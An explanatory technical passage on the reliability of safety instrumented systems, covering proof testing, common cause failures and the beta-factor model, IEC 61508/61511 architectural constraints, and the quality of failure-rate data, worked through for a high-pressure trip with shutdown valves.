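They then multiply the total by 0.89, a score for how far the plant can trust the test result. The score comes from a checklist with questions such as whether the equipment measures the actual movement of the valve stem. The resulting coverage is 58%, close to the 60% in the trip example. Partial strokes would help less in a process where leakage is the main concern, since they cannot show whether a closed valve is tight.

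The coverage of an imperfect full test is easy to overstate when the test is combined with partial strokes. exida's *Why does my proof test coverage change with partial stroke testing* explains that failures already found by partial strokes no longer count towards the full test's coverage. Suppose a full test would reveal 90 of 100 hidden failures, and partial strokes reveal 60 of those 90. The full test then finds 30 of the remaining 40, so its coverage drops from 90% to 75% although the test is unchanged.

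For the yearly tested valve with a 20-year life, monthly partial strokes lower the PFDavg only from 2.9 × 10⁻² to 2.4 × 10⁻². Most of what remains comes from the ten failures that neither test reveals. An engineer who still used 90% coverage for the full test would calculate 1.2 × 10⁻², half the correct value.

### When testing causes failures

A test can leave a function worse than before. Hauge and colleagues mention technicians who leave a function overridden after maintenance, or who forget to reopen the small valve that isolates a transmitter from the process. The transmitter then measures trapped pressure instead of the pressure in the vessel.

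The simple formula leaves this out, but the effect is easy to estimate. If a technician leaves the transmitter isolated after one test in 1,000, and nobody notices before the next test, the probability of failure rises by 10⁻³. That would take the high-pressure trip from 4.8 × 10⁻³ to 5.8 × 10⁻³, above its target. Testing more often would not reduce this contribution, because there would be proportionally more mistakes, even though each would last for a shorter time. Operators may notice a frozen reading, though this is less likely at an unmanned site.

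Partial stroke equipment introduces its own faults. Rausand and Lundteigen list extra wear on components such as the solenoid, and a timer that fails to reset and lets the valve close completely. A faulty position indicator may also show movement that did not happen. They also say that a plant which uses partial strokes to postpone full tests may see more of the failures that only full closure can test for, such as a valve that no longer seals.

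Some plants can get test results without closing valves just for a test. When a plant shuts down for another reason, its control system may record which valves closed and how quickly. Hauge and colleagues accept that these records may replace a test if they give the same information and the plant separately tests whatever the shutdown did not activate. Reliability calculations normally don't count the discovery of a failure during a real demand as a benefit, because the safety function has already failed when it was needed.

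### The peak before a test

Just before a test, the probability that a component has failed is λDU·τ, twice its PFDavg. For the yearly tested valve, this peak is 2.0 × 10⁻². Hauge and colleagues note that a function can meet its limit on average while exceeding it at the end of each test interval.

If demands are equally likely at any time, the average still gives the correct accident frequency, but it can mislead if demands cluster. For example, if a plant tests the valve every spring and has most of its pressure problems in winter, the relevant figure is the average over the last three months of the interval, about 1.8 × 10⁻² instead of 1.0 × 10⁻². Multiplying two protective devices' averages is also risky when the plant tests both on the same day, because their probabilities of being out of order then peak at the same time.

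### More detailed calculation methods

The simple formula is usually enough for a single trip with three parts. Its limits matter more when parts depend on each other, when the order of events matters, or when failure rates change with age. ISO's *Petroleum, petrochemical and natural gas industries* (2013), a technical report on reliability calculations, compares the main alternatives.

A fault tree starts from the failure of the whole function and works down to its causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, such as a failed transmitter or a seized valve. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, such as the failure of both redundant valves. The analyst then finds the smallest combinations of causes that make the function fail and adds up their probabilities. Lundteigen observes that starting from failure often leads people to include more causes, such as human errors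 and faults in neighbouring systems. A basic fault tree handles large systems well, but it treats each part as either working or failed, and modelling changes over time requires care.

Markov models describe a system as a set of states with constant rates of moving between them. They can distinguish a hidden failure from a detected one under repair, or a fully working system from one running on its last working channel. To include proof tests, analysts divide time into phases and reassign the states at the end of each phase. In the valve example, a proof test would return a valve with a detectable failure to the working state, but a valve with an undetectable failure would stay failed until its overhaul. The model gives the probability of failure over time, including its peaks, as well as the average. According to *Reliability modeling subsea SIS partial testing subject to delayed restoration*,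 researchers have also used such models to derive general PFDavg formulas that include partial tests and repair times.

The weakness of Markov models is their size. Ten components that each either work or fail already give 1,024 possible states. Computer tools can handle larger models. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe software that checks a Markov model against a formally stated requirement, including the failure limits behind SILs. They report that the check can still require a lot of computation when a system has many components or the probabilities are very low.

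Simulation does not require constant failure rates. The analyst models the components, often as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between states as events occur. A computer runs the model many times with random failure times and counts how often the function is unavailable. The model can include a valve that wears faster as it ages, or a repair that has to wait for a ship or a spare part. Estimating the probability of rare failures takes many runs, but in 2013 ISO considered probabilities as low as 10⁻⁵ over a year manageable on a personal computer.

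ISO warns against using a formula as a "magic recipe" or software as a black box, because the resulting errors often make a system look safer than it is. A more detailed method cannot correct a poor estimate of test coverage. For the valve tested yearly, replacing the straight-line approximation with the exact exponential changes the calculated probability of failure by less than 1%, while lowering the test coverage from 100% to 90% almost triples it.

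## How much does redundancy help?

Test-closing the shutdown valve four times a year would bring the high-pressure trip within its target, but each test interrupts production. The plant could instead install a second valve in the same inlet pipe, so that either valve can isolate the vessel. Each valve is out of order about 1% of the time when tested yearly. If their failures were unrelated, both would be out of order only about 0.01% of the time, a hundredfold improvement. The real gain is much smaller, because some causes disable both valves together.

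### Voting

Engineers call each redundant path a channel and describe the arrangement as MooN, read "M out of N". The function acts when M of its N channels call for action. A single valve is 1oo1. Two valves in one pipe are 1oo2, because only one of them has to close. If the gas entered through two pipes, each with its own valve, both valves would have to close, and the arrangement would be 2oo2. Three transmitters are 2oo3 if the logic solver trips when any two of them show high pressure.

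The table uses the trip's pressure transmitter, tested yearly, and assumes for now that all failures are independent.

| Voting | Fails dangerously when | PFDavg | For the transmitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | The only channel fails | λDU·τ/2 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 1oo2 | Both channels fail | (λDU·τ)²/3 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2oo2 | Either channel fails | λDU·τ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 2oo3 | Any two channels fail | (λDU·τ)² | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

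Adding a transmitter can make the function less safe. With 2oo2 voting, dangerous failure is twice as likely as with a single transmitter, but some plants accept this to get fewer spurious trips. 2oo3 voting has three times the PFDavg of 1oo2 because three pairs of transmitters can fail instead of one.

The 3 in the 1oo2 formula comes from averaging. At time t after a test, the probability that both channels have failed is (λDU·t)², which averages (λDU·τ)²/3 over the interval. Multiplying the two channels' averages would give (λDU·τ)²/4, which is too low because both probabilities peak just before the next test. For the two valves, the product is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, whereas the correct figure for independent failures is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

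### The beta-factor model

The most widely used way to include common cause failures, which disable several channels together, is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides each channel's failure rate into two parts:

λDU = (1 − β)·λDU + β·λDU

The common cause factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partner. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give the resulting formula for two identical channels in a 1oo2 arrangement:

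PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)·λDU·τ)²/3 + β·λDU·τ/2

The second term has the same form as the formula for a single component because the second valve gives no protection against a shared failure. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, SINTEF's data handbook (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), gives a β of 0.08 for shutdown valves. At that value, 0.18 of each valve's 2.3 hidden dangerous failures per million hours would disable both valves, which is one shared failure in about 620 years.

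| Part of the valve pair's PFDavg | Tested yearly | Tested quarterly |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Shared failures | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Total | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

With yearly tests, the second valve cuts the valve part's probability of failure by a factor of 11, compared with the factor of 100 expected if the valves failed independently. Shared causes account for nearly nine-tenths of the probability that remains. With every part tested yearly, the whole function has a PFDavg of 3.2 × 10⁻³, which is within the target of 5 × 10⁻³. The single transmitter now contributes more than two-thirds of that PFDavg.

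Further redundancy would achieve little under the model's assumption that a shared cause always disables every channel, however many there are. A third valve, with any one of the three able to isolate the vessel, would remove almost all of the independent part but leave the shared part at 8.1 × 10⁻⁴.

That assumption is too pessimistic when only one of three valves must work, and it can be too optimistic for 2oo3, where two failures disable the function. SINTEF's version of the model therefore treats β as the probability that, when one channel fails, a particular other channel fails with it. If two have failed from a shared cause, it assumes that the third also fails half the time. Compared with 1oo2, the contribution from shared causes is then half as large for 1oo3 and twice as large for 2oo3. IEC 61508-6 has its own multipliers. The 61508 Association applies a factor of 1.5 to the 2oo3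 parts of its example function, which lowers the risk reduction factor from 777 to 717.

IEC 61508 also includes a model of shocks, such as power surges, that hit all the channels at once. If each of three channels independently has a 20% chance of failing in a shock, all three fail in 0.8% of shocks and at least two fail in 10.4%. A shock is therefore 13 times as likely to defeat 2oo3 voting as 1oo3. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, the shock rate is hard to find because someone would have to record even the shocks that caused no failure.

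### Estimating β from a checklist

Few plants have enough failures to measure their own β, but they can estimate it with a checklist in IEC 61508-6. Of its 37 yes-or-no questions, 20 are about physical design, 10 are about people and procedures, and the rest are about analysis and the environment. Each "yes" adds points, and a table converts the total into a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves, or between 0.5% and 5% for logic solvers.

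Rausand and Lundteigen report several criticisms: many of the questions are ambiguous even to designers, the standard does not explain the scores, and β changes in steps, so a plant that makes one or two improvements may see no change. The 61508 Association finds that engineers typically use the most conservative values without a proper evaluation. For sensors and valves that means a β of 10%, which field data suggest is not always conservative.

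### SINTEF's study of shared failures

For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, covering three to four years at each. In meetings lasting three to five days, the researchers and the plants' specialists classified each failure. They counted failures as shared if components of the same type failed from the same root cause and the failures were found in the same test or at about the same time.

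| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Of these, in shared events | Suggested β | β in SINTEF's 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure relief valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

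The suggested values are two to four times the earlier ones, which were based mainly on expert judgement and figures from the nuclear industry. Calculations may therefore have overstated the reliability of redundant systems.

The new values also involve judgement. Shared events accounted for 68 of the 279 shutdown valve failures, or 24%, but this overstates β for a redundant pair because one event disabled 19 valves, most of which were probably not each other's backup. Counting every event as only two failures gives 10%, and an estimate that allows for the size of the affected group gives 16%. Hauge and colleagues chose 12%. Their data contain only 12 shared events for these valves, and the notifications often lacked a cause. They also left out common-cause failures that surfaced in different test intervals, so the count may miss some.

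Differences between sites matter more than the choice of estimate. For shutdown valves, β ranged from 5% to 40% across installations. At one site, every hidden dangerous failure of a fire damper was part of a shared event.

Ottermo and colleagues cite this study as the basis for the updated β values in their handbook, but they give 8% for shutdown valves, not 12%. The next table shows how much the choice of value affects the high-pressure trip with two valves and yearly tests.

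| β | Where the value comes from | PFDavg of the valve pair | PFDavg of the whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2013 handbook, and the best site | 0.6 × 10⁻³ | 2.9 × 10⁻³ |
| 8% | 2021 handbook | 0.9 × 10⁻³ | 3.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 12% | 2015 study | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 40% | The worst site | 4.1 × 10⁻³ | 6.4 × 10⁻³ |

The trip meets its target with any of the three published values of β but would miss it at the worst site. To meet the target, β can be no more than about 26%.

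### What the valves had in common

Hauge and colleagues attribute 45% of the shared failures of shutdown valves to design, 35% to operation, maintenance and modifications, and 20% to the environment. The 19 valves that failed together closed too slowly because their hydraulic connections were badly designed. Another 11 were designed to open when they lost power, but the plant needed valves that close. Ten valves on pipelines at one installation closed under normal pressure but not at low pressure, because of oxidised gaskets and creased springs. Six more failed because temperature changes thickened or thinned their hydraulic oil, and two had wrongly mounted solenoids.

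Among pressure transmitters, calibration and set-up played a larger part. Five gave wrong readings because of unclear measuring principles and incorrect calibration, and three had their measuring range set up the wrong way round. Three others, located close together, had clogged tubing.

Most of these are systematic failures, and the researchers regard practically all common cause failures as systematic. The beta-factor model therefore includes some human mistakes in a calculation that mainly covers random hardware failures. It treats them as occurring at a constant rate, although a valve of the wrong type is wrong from the day it is installed.

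### Separation, staggered tests and diversity

A shared failure needs a root cause, such as sand in the gas, and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause, such as their position in the same pipe. Engineers can address either one. A sand filter removes the cause and also protects each valve individually. When engineers can't control the cause, as with snow or sea spray, they have to weaken the coupling.

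Separating redundant devices, by distance or by independent connections, makes it less likely that one cause will disable them all. Two pressure transmitters that share one connection to a vessel both stop sensing its pressure if solids plug that connection, but if each has its own connection, one may keep working.

Staggered testing means testing the valves at different times, for example one in January and the other in July. If something disables both valves at once, the next test of either valve reveals it, and repairing that valve restores the function. The shared failure stays hidden for three months on average instead of six. For the valve pair, this roughly halves the total PFDavg, from 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁴, with no extra tests. A technician is also less likely to make the same mistake on both valves if they are serviced on different days. But closing either valve stops the gas,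 so production stops twice a year.

ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, defines diversity as using components that perform the same function but have different attributes, so that a common cause is less likely to disable them all. Hauge and colleagues consider diversity valuable for level measurement, where one measuring principle may fail as the liquid's density changes. They expect less benefit for valves and pressure transmitters. Diversity can also lead to more mistakes, because technicians who maintain many kinds of device become less familiar with each one.

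The benefit is difficult to calculate. For channels with different failure rates, Rausand and Lundteigen describe applying β to the geometric mean of the rates, but warn that the result may be unrealistic if the rates are far apart. For example, rates of 0.01 and 10 per million hours have a geometric mean of 0.32. A β of 10% then implies 0.032 shared failures per million hours, about three times the better device's total failure rate.

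In *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis*, Nero (2025) gives each channel its own β. The effective β falls by 4% to 28% in the case studies, though these reductions are calculated from a model rather than from counts of failures. Even the largest would leave the valve pair with a β of 5.8%, and shared failures would still outweigh independent ones by almost five to one.

### Why different designs can still fail together

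Two valves from different manufacturers may still depend on the same air supply, maintenance team and specification. If an engineer sets the trip point too high, both valves close too late. Hauge and colleagues describe a shutdown during a fire in which several emergency valves closed too slowly. All of them used one recently overhauled hydraulic unit, and air had probably remained in the lines. Using valves from different manufacturers would not have removed that dependence. The researchers recommend modelling such a unit as a separate component instead of including it in β.

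A single fire, flood or earthquake can also disable pieces of equipment that have no parts in common. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) warn that the most severe hazards can threaten more than one level of defence at once.

The probability that redundant valves all fail cannot be lower than the probability of a cause that defeats them all. Multiplying the valves' individual probabilities leaves out such causes, so three valves that each fail once in 100 demands do not by themselves justify a claim of one failure in a million. The shared part of the valve pair's failure probability would be as low as 10⁻⁴ only if β were 1%, the lowest value the IEC checklist allows for valves. To claim a lower probability, a plant would need evidence about the shared causes, not just better figures for the individual valves.

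The same limit applies to people. A 2026 draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* asks analysts to consider dependence between people and to avoid unrealistically low combined probabilities of human error. If two operators each miss an alarm one time in ten, they may both miss it far more often than one time in 100, because each may assume the other is dealing with it.

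## Why do the standards limit designs that pass the calculation?

The designer of the high-pressure trip might assume 0.5 hidden dangerous failures per million hours for the shutdown valve, instead of the 2.3 that SINTEF estimates from offshore experience. With one valve and yearly tests of every part, the calculated PFDavg is 4.5 × 10⁻³, which meets the target of 5 × 10⁻³. If the valve fails at the offshore rate, the trip's PFDavg is 12.3 × 10⁻³, which is too high even for the SIL 2 band.

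IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 limit the harm from such errors with architectural constraints, which set a minimum level of redundancy for each SIL. A design must meet this minimum however low its calculated PFDavg is. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, describes the constraints as a restraint on trust in the calculation.

Another reason for caution, besides the failure rates, is that an analyst may overlook a way in which a component can fail, as Lundteigen and Rausand (2006) point out in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements*. Better models can correct some omissions but cannot remove the uncertainty in the failure rates. Lundteigen and Rausand describe the constraints as a precaution that requires the designer to add protection when the evidence for safety is insufficient.

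### Hardware fault tolerance

Hardware fault tolerance (HFT) is the number of dangerous faults a subsystem can have and still perform its function. For an MooN group,

HFT = N − M

A single valve has an HFT of 0. Two valves in one pipe (1oo2) have an HFT of 1, and so do three transmitters with 2oo3 voting. Two valves that both have to close (2oo2) have an HFT of 0.

The standards apply the constraints separately to the sensors, the logic solver and the final elements, such as valves. The SIL claimed for the whole function can be no higher than the lowest SIL among these subsystems.

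### Route 1H

IEC 61508 offers two methods for finding the minimum HFT, Route 1H and Route 2H. Under Route 1H, the minimum depends on how well engineers understand the component and on how its failures divide between safe and dangerous.

A type A component has well-defined failure modes, fully predictable behaviour when faulty, and enough dependable data to support its claimed failure rates. A component that lacks any of these is type B. Lundteigen generally counts valves and switches as type A. Logic solvers are usually type B, because nobody can be certain of knowing every way their hardware and software may fail. Smart transmitters, which contain a processor, are usually type B as well, but a conventional analogue transmitter with a long record of use may be type A.

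The safe failure fraction (SFF) is

SFF = (λS + λDD) ÷ (λS + λDD + λDU)

where λS is the rate of safe failures, and λDD and λDU are the rates of detected and undetected dangerous failures, as before. A detected dangerous failure counts in the numerator only if the plant repairs it quickly compared with the time a hazard takes to develop, or if the system responds by moving the process to its safe state.

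The table gives the highest SIL that a group of identical components may claim.

| SFF if type A | SFF if type B | HFT 0 | HFT 1 | HFT 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| Below 60% | 60% to 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 60% to 90% | 90% to 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 90% or more | 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

For the shutdown valve, Ottermo and colleagues give 4.5 critical failures per million hours, of which 2.0 are safe, 0.2 are dangerous but detected, and 2.3 are dangerous and undetected. The SFF is therefore (2.0 + 0.2) ÷ 4.5, or 49%.

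The transmitter's diagnostic coverage is 62%. Its SFF is at least that high, because safe failures can only raise it. The table below assumes the SFF is under 90%, which is true if the transmitter has fewer than 3.7 safe failures per million hours.

| Part of the trip | Type | SFF | Highest SIL for a single device | Devices needed for SIL 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional transmitter | A | 62% to 90% | SIL 2 | 1 |
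| Smart transmitter | B | 62% to 90% | SIL 1 | 2 |
| Logic processor | B | Over 99% | SIL 3 | 1 |
| Shutdown valve | A | 49% | SIL 1 | 2 |

With quarterly valve tests, the single-valve trip meets its numerical target, but Route 1H limits it to SIL 1. Testing the valve more often would not raise this limit, because the safe failure fraction (SFF) does not depend on the test interval. A second valve in the same pipe would raise the hardware fault tolerance (HFT) to 1 and allow SIL 2. If the trip uses a smart transmitter, SIL 2 would also require a second transmitter.

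### Combining unlike channels

Some groups contain different devices, such as a pressure transmitter and a level transmitter that can each trip the same valve. The designer first finds the SIL that could be claimed for each device alone. If a channel has several devices in series, its level is the lowest of theirs. The group's level is that of its best channel plus the group's HFT.

Lundteigen describes three channels that could individually claim SIL 1, SIL 1 and SIL 2. With 1oo3 voting, the hardware fault tolerance is 2, so the group may claim SIL 4. Without one of the SIL 1 channels, the group could claim SIL 3, and without the SIL 2 channel, only SIL 2.

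The rule is generous because every extra channel that raises the HFT adds a full level, however weak that channel is. It also makes no allowance for common cause failures. Suppose the plant pairs its valve, which has an SFF of 49%, with a different model that has an SFF of 65%. The rule allows SIL 3 for the pair. But if each valve has 2.3 hidden dangerous failures per million hours and β is 12%, the calculated PFDavg with yearly testing is 1.3 × 10⁻³, which is too high for SIL 3.

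### Route 2H and IEC 61511

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 introduced Route 2H, according to O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*. This route does not use the safe failure fraction. The minimum hardware fault tolerance depends only on the safety integrity level and the demand mode, provided there is enough field experience to support the failure rates. IEC 61511-1:2016 contains a table derived from Route 2H.

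| Required SIL | Minimum HFT, low demand | Minimum HFT, high demand or continuous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |

The 2016 standard's table lists SIL 3 only for high-demand and continuous mode. The low-demand figure comes from the Route 2H table in PTQ (2024), a refining industry magazine.

The process industry standard, IEC 61511, therefore allows a single valve for a SIL 2 function in low-demand mode. It also permits either route in IEC 61508 instead of its own table. The same trip can be limited to SIL 1 under Route 1H and qualify for SIL 2 under IEC 61511.

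The results differ because the two methods guard against optimistic data in different ways. Route 1H requires redundancy when too few of a component's failures are safe or detected, even if its failure rate is low and well documented. IEC 61511-1:2016 instead requires failure rates based on field feedback from similar devices in a similar environment. The designer must also use an upper confidence limit of at least 70%, which is a rate high enough to give at least 70% confidence that the true rate is no higher.

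For the valve, this limit is 2.4 failures per million hours, barely above the best estimate of 2.3, because the data from Ottermo and colleagues cover 92 million hours for such valves. With less data, the limit is much further above the estimate. One facility in their data had 12 valves and a single hidden dangerous failure in 420,000 hours, which gives an estimate of 2.4 per million hours. From that facility's data alone, the 70% limit would be about 5.8. Even with quarterly tests, the valve's PFDavg would then be 6.4 × 10⁻³, more than the target for the whole trip.

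Using 2.4 raises the trip's PFDavg with quarterly valve tests from 4.8 × 10⁻³ to 4.9 × 10⁻³, so the single valve still passes. But a similar adjustment to the transmitter's rate, from 0.5 to 0.53 per million hours, would push the total over the target.

Route 2H also builds uncertainty into the calculation, and Lundteigen mentions 90% as a typical confidence level. If the valve failed at a rate of 2.6 per million hours, the top of SINTEF's 90% confidence interval, the trip would have a PFDavg of 5.1 × 10⁻³ and narrowly miss its target. The plant would then have to test more often or add redundancy because of the calculation, not the HFT table.

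There is no agreed amount of field experience that justifies Route 2H. Lundteigen cites exida's suggestion of 30 million hours across at least ten applications. A product with 1,000 units in service takes 3.4 years to accumulate those hours. The manufacturer also depends on its customers to report failures completely, and a change to the product's hardware or software can invalidate the earlier record.

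SINTEF's valve data cover more than 30 million hours but combine many sizes and designs, so a plant would still have to show that the data represent its own valve. A note in IEC 61511-1:2016 calls the lack of data that reflect the operating environment "a recurrent shortcoming" of these calculations. A plant that uses the standard's more lenient table without suitable data loses the protection of Route 1H with nothing to replace it.

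The first edition of IEC 61511, from 2003, was stricter about valves. Lundteigen and Rausand show that it required an HFT of 1 for sensors and valves in a SIL 2 function, although a plant could reduce this to 0 under certain conditions. The 2016 edition revised the table and deleted the term "safe failure fraction", according to O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511*.

The current minimum has an exception for equipment without programmable logic, such as valves. A plant may use less redundancy if the extra device would cause additional failures and make the process less safe overall. It must document the reasons, and if the resulting hardware fault tolerance is 0, it must also show that the relevant dangerous failures are unlikely enough to disregard.

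### Does the SFF measure safety?

A manufacturer can raise the SFF without making a device less dangerous. If the valve had 3.25 safe failures per million hours instead of 2.0, the fraction would become

(3.25 + 0.2) ÷ (3.25 + 0.2 + 2.3) = 60%

A single valve could then qualify for SIL 2 under Route 1H, although it would fail dangerously just as often as before. The only change would be that it closed spuriously more often, about once every 35 years instead of once every 57. To reach 60% by making the valve safer, the manufacturer would have to cut its hidden dangerous failures by more than a third, from 2.3 to 1.5 per million hours.

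Lundteigen and Rausand criticised this effect in 2006. The first edition of IEC 61508 counted any failure that was not dangerous as safe, so a manufacturer could even add features irrelevant to the safety function and count those features' failures as safe. In the valve example, an indicator lamp with 1.25 failures per million hours would have been enough to reach 60%.

The 2010 edition closed this loophole. According to O'Reilly, it emphasised that "safe" failures are only those that force a safe state, such as a spurious trip. Slides by Lundteigen show that it also introduced a separate category for failures with no effect on the safety function, so the lamp's failures would no longer count towards the SFF. But if the valve's actuator leaked air more often, letting the spring close the valve, those extra failures would still raise the SFF. SINTEF's figure of 2.0 already leaves out failures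 with no effect, so the valve's SFF of 49% is consistent with the newer definition.

Another weakness of the SFF is that it is a ratio, as Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*. A valve with 12 failures per million hours, of which 4.6 are dangerous and hidden, has an SFF of 62%. Route 1H would allow it alone in a SIL 2 function, although it fails dangerously twice as often as the valve in the example.

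The result can also depend on what counts as a diagnostic test. If partial stroke tests reveal 60% of the valve's hidden failures and the designer counts these failures as detected, the SFF rises from 49% to 80%. Partial strokes do improve safety, unlike extra spurious closures, but a monthly test may leave a fault hidden for weeks, while continuous self-tests reveal it almost at once. Lundteigen and Rausand found that the standards did not make clear whether a test's frequency helped determine if it was diagnostic, or only whether it was automatic. Lundteigen later set the condition that the plant must deal with a detected failure quickly, which would make it hard to count monthly strokes as diagnostic tests.

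The 2006 paper proposed replacing the SFF with a diagnostic failure fraction:

DFF = λDD ÷ (λS + λDD + λDU)

The valve's DFF is 4.4%. The additional safe failures would lower it to 3.5%, so the manufacturer would gain nothing by adding them. IEC would have to recalibrate the HFT tables for the new measure. Three years later, Lundteigen and Rausand (2009) went further in *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508* and called the SFF an "unnecessary concept".

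Edition 3 of IEC 61508 seems likely to keep the architectural constraints. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 2 retains the separate tables for type A and type B components and the annex on calculating the SFF. The constraints are not on IEC's list of changes as of November 2026. If the new requirements for diagnostic functions set a clear limit on the interval between diagnostic tests, they would settle how designers should count partial strokes.

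### The case for requiring redundancy

Despite the objections to the SFF, a minimum HFT can protect against underestimated failure rates. With one valve tested quarterly, the trip meets its target only if the valve has at most 2.5 hidden dangerous failures per million hours, 8% more than SINTEF's estimate. With two valves tested yearly and a β of 8%, the trip meets its target at rates up to 5.7, about two and a half times the estimate. If the designer who assumed a rate of 0.5 had been required to install a second valve, the trip's actual PFDavg would have been 3.2 × 10⁻³, within the target despite the error.

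The case for the particular minimums in the tables is less clear. Lundteigen and Rausand question the basis for the relationship between SFF, HFT and SIL, and ask whether such prescriptive rules give false comfort. In their 2006 paper, they also found no clear evidence that the constraints deal with complexity better than calculations do. They still consider the constraints useful for preserving good engineering practice.

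Lundteigen and Rausand concluded in 2009 that architectural constraints may be necessary to compensate for systematic failures. A second valve can compensate for a systematic failure only if the underlying mistake does not affect both valves.

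## How reliable are the failure-rate data?

The calculations for the high-pressure trip assume that the shutdown valve has 2.3 hidden dangerous failures per million hours, a figure from Norwegian oil and gas plants. Schmitt-Pauksztat and Hablawetz (2022), in *Random Failures of Mechanical Components in Safety Instrumented Systems*, give a rate of less than 0.1 for valves in chemical plants. With yearly tests of every part, the trip's PFDavg is 12.3 × 10⁻³ at the first rate and 2.7 × 10⁻³ at the second. The target is 5 × 10⁻³, so the trip passes only at the second rate.

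### Records from plants

Oil and gas companies have pooled their failure records in the OREDA database since 1981. *DNV GL Digital Platform Offers 40 Years Reliability Data*, an article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, reports that the database holds 43,000 failure records for 18,000 pieces of equipment at almost 300 installations. The last printed handbook appeared in 2015, and an online service has since replaced it, according to OREDA's *Standards & publications*.

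SINTEF's PDS handbook for safety equipment once relied mainly on OREDA. Some values in SINTEF's *Reliability Data for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010) also rested partly or wholly on expert judgement because data were scarce. For the 2021 edition, Ottermo and colleagues drew mainly on the plants' own maintenance records. Equipment experts and operating staff reviewed about 30,000 notifications and work orders by hand. They typically classified each failure as dangerous undetected, dangerous detected, safe or non-critical. The data come from 54 facilities and seven operators and cover more than 3 billion operating hours for equipment above the sea surface.

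The sorting matters because sites define failure differently. exida's *Combining Field Failure Data with New Instrument Design Margins* (2014) reports that these differences alone change failure rates by a factor of 2 to 20. A valve that closes in 14 seconds instead of 10 may be a dangerous failure at one plant and a routine repair at another.

The manual work also slows updates. *APOS 2.0* (Lundteigen and Håbrekke, 2026) describes a pilot in which operators send SINTEF machine-readable failure data on shutdown valves and gas detectors for the next update.

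Field records are sparse for some equipment. Ottermo and colleagues had little operating experience with logic solvers, so they relied heavily on expert judgement and manufacturers' figures. The trip can tolerate only a limited error in the logic solver's failure rate. If the solver failed ten times as often as assumed, the PFDavg with quarterly valve tests would rise from 4.8 × 10⁻³ to 5.6 × 10⁻³.

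### Predicting a rate from the design

A new product has no field record, and many products become obsolete before they accumulate a useful one. Manufacturers therefore use failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA), a method that exida's engineers developed and first published in 1992. The company describes the method roughly as follows.

1. The analyst lists every component in the device and every way each one can fail.
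2. A component database supplies the failure rate for each of these failure modes in the expected environment.
3. The analyst works out what each failure would do to the device, and whether its self-tests would reveal the failure.
4. Adding up the rates gives totals for safe, dangerous detected and dangerous undetected failures.
5. Engineers check a sample of the results by introducing faults into a real device.

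If the spring in a valve's actuator fails 0.1 times per million hours, and 60% of those failures prevent the valve from closing, the spring adds 0.06 failures per million hours to the valve's dangerous failure rate. A leaking air seal that lets the spring close the valve adds to the safe failure rate. The classification depends on the use, since a fault that holds a valve open is harmless if the valve's task is to open.

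An FMEDA counts only failures of the product itself, but OREDA also includes failures caused by maintenance. exida's *OREDA Data vs. FMEDA Data* gives this as one reason why OREDA's rates are higher. Another is that OREDA combines old and new designs, while an FMEDA covers one design.

Dearden's *Modifying SIL-Certified Equipment Failure Rates on the Basis of Deployment* lists some causes of failure that the analysis leaves out: people standing on equipment, scaffolding hitting it, lightning strikes, and failed process connections. The analysis would also miss a plugged line to the trip's transmitter, because the transmitter itself still works.

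exida's answer is to add the site's contribution separately when calculating PFDavg. That works if the designer actually does it. A designer who copies the certificate's rate into the formula has assumed a plant where nobody makes mistakes.

### How far certificates and field records differ

Dearden compares typical field values with typical values from manufacturers' certificates. The figures are mean times between dangerous failures.

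| Device | Field database, years | Certificate, years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter | 150 | 1,000 | 6.7 |
| Level transmitter | 115 | 140 | 1.2 |
| Flow transmitter | 225 | 900 | 4.0 |
| Temperature transmitter | 150 | 2,900 | 19 |
| Remotely operated valve | 115 | 200 | 1.7 |
| Solenoid valve | 125 | 200 | 1.6 |

These are rough, representative numbers, not matched measurements of the same devices. Field sources also disagree. SINTEF's rate for all dangerous failures of a shutdown valve is 2.5 per million hours, or one every 46 years, compared with one every 115 years in the table.

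Dearden suggests correcting a certified failure rate by adding one dangerous failure per 300 years for a sensor or valve in ordinary conditions. A transmitter certified at one dangerous failure per 750 years would then be rated at one per 217 years, and even a perfect transmitter would be rated at one per 300 years. He admits that the 300-year figure has little scientific basis.

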